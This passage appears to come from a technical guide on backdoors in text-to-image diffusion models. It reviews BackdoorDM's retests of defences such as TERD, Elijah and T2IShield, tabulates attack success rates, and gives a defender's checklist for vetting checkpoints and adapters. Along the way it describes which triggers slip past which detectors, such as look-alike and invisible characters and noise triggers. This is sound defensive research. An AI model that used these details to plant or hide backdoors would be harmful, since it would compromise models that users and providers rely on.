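Confirming a very low false alarm rate takes many prompts. As a rule of thumb, if a check raises no alarms on n harmless prompts, its true false alarm rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without an alarm, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. At the speeds measured above, running 30,000 prompts would take 3.4 hours with DAA-S, 27 hours with FTT and more than two weeks with UFID.

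In step 6, the defender plants backdoors to get labelled triggered prompts without needing to know the attacker's trigger. Planting one can be quick. In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues planted an EvilEdit backdoor in 17 seconds and a Rickrolling one in less than five minutes, though BadT2I's object backdoor took nearly four hours. The measured recall applies only to the attacks that the defender plants, and it may overestimate recall on an attack designed to evade the detector. But it does show when a threshold is so strict that the detector catches nothing.

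### BackdoorDM's retests

BackdoorDM is useful because this literature has few independent retests. In it, Lin and colleagues reimplemented two defences against noise triggers, TERD and Elijah, and two against text triggers, T2IShield and the prompt-altering program by Chew and colleagues.

TERD's input-level check correctly classified all triggered and clean noise samples for BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion. The triggers in these attacks were simple patterns such as a grey box, so the result is consistent with TERD's poor scores on the difficult triggers in Truong and Le's tests.

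Elijah's repair was less consistent. Lin and colleagues measured the mean squared error between pictures from triggered inputs and the attacker's target, so a larger value after the repair is better. The error rose from 0.02 to 0.36 for BadDiffusion, but only from 0.07 to 0.11 for TrojDiff. It did not change for InviBackdoor, an attack whose noise trigger is trained to be hard to see.

The text defences had to deal with backdoors that replace a dog with a cat. GPT-4o judged whether the attack had worked (figures in per cent):

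| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, T2IShield | Success, altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 96.8 | 0 | 100 |
| BadT2I | 40.3 | 0 | 83.3 |
| Textual inversion | 88.7 | 0 | 40.0 |
| DreamBooth | 51.3 | 0 | – |
| EvilEdit | 61.1 | 0 | 45.0 |

T2IShield's zeros do not show a successful defence, because accuracy on harmless prompts also fell to zero for every attack, from between 71% and 84%. The share of the remaining prompt that the model drew correctly fell to zero too. Either the repair destroyed the models' ability to follow any prompt, or something went wrong in the evaluation. The original T2IShield tests give some support to the second explanation, because ReFACT preserved the pictures well in them, but they covered only Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion.

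The prompt-altering program hardly affected harmless prompts, but it didn't stop the attacks reliably. Lin and colleagues used only its synonym replacement, which can leave the Rickrolling trigger, the character ô, in place. The full program first replaces look-alike characters. It is harder to explain why BadT2I's trigger became twice as effective, because the trigger is an invisible character and altering the other words should not have that effect.

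BackdoorDM has few results on detection in text-to-image models. It reports no recall or false alarm rate for T2IShield, doesn't test UFID, DAA, NaviT2I or SET, and doesn't include IBA among its attacks. The retests therefore can't settle the disagreements between the published detector scores.

The benchmark's measurements of the attacks may be more useful for choosing a check. Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o to estimate how much of the rest of the prompt survived in a triggered picture. The figure was 5.5% for whole-prompt Rickrolling and 30% for textual inversion, compared with 82% for BadT2I's object backdoor and 85% for EvilEdit. A check that relies on trigger dominance has a strong signal when little of the prompt survives and almost none when most of it does.

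### Which checks to run first

A customer who sees only images should begin by screening them for the content they most want to avoid, because screening works whatever the trigger is. They can then rewrite prompts whose exact wording doesn't matter, and run UFID on a sample of the traffic or on prompts that have produced strange pictures. If the provider shares a log of the predicted noise, TNC-Detect is a better choice than UFID because it covers more kinds of target and needs no extra pictures. None of these steps can prove that the model has no backdoor. If even one bad picture would be a serious problem, the customer should choose a provider that can document where its model came from.

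Someone who has downloaded an adapter should scan it with TokenScanner, which takes seconds. They should then generate pictures for the five highest-scoring tokens, with and without the adapter. A legitimate activation word should produce the advertised subject or style. If another token produces unrelated content, the user should discard the adapter.

For a full checkpoint, the cheapest steps come before any detector:

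1. If the uploader presents the file as an exact copy of an official release, compare its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the official one. If they differ, reject the file and download the official version.
2. If the text encoder isn't supposed to differ from the official one, replace it. This removes Rickrolling and IBA backdoors. If the model needs its own encoder, scan that encoder with AMDET and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.
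3. Generate the starting noise on the server, with software from a trusted source, to keep noise triggers out. If users must supply noise, screen it with DisDet and search the model with PureDiffusion.
4. Screen prompts with NaviT2I, using a threshold set on the service's own traffic. Add DAA-S if sentence-structure triggers are a concern and the encoder is not replaceable. Flagging a prompt when either detector does will raise more false alarms than using one alone.
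5. Confirm each alarm by replacing the suspected words and comparing the pictures. For a suspected sentence structure, reorder the sentence while keeping its meaning.

SET is a reasonable second check in step 4 if the defender has first tested it on planted backdoors, but its results vary too much with the settings for the defender to rely on it alone. UFID adds little for this defender because the checks that need less computation also detect whole-image backdoors.

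An organisation that has the training data and a trusted base model can avoid the suspect weights by repeating the fine-tuning. It still has to check the data for poisoned examples, which would plant the backdoor again.

A defender who confirms a trigger should normally reject the model, even if a repair tool can remove that trigger. One encoder can hold dozens of backdoors, so removing one trigger doesn't rule out others. Repair makes sense mainly when the model has abilities that the defender can't get elsewhere, and the defender should keep screening prompts afterward.

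A defender should also reject a checkpoint, even without a confirmed trigger, if a trusted model does the job equally well, if one missed trigger would cause unacceptable harm, or if the defender can't collect enough harmless prompts to set a usable threshold. A period without alarms is weak evidence that a model is clean, because an attacker may not have used the trigger yet.
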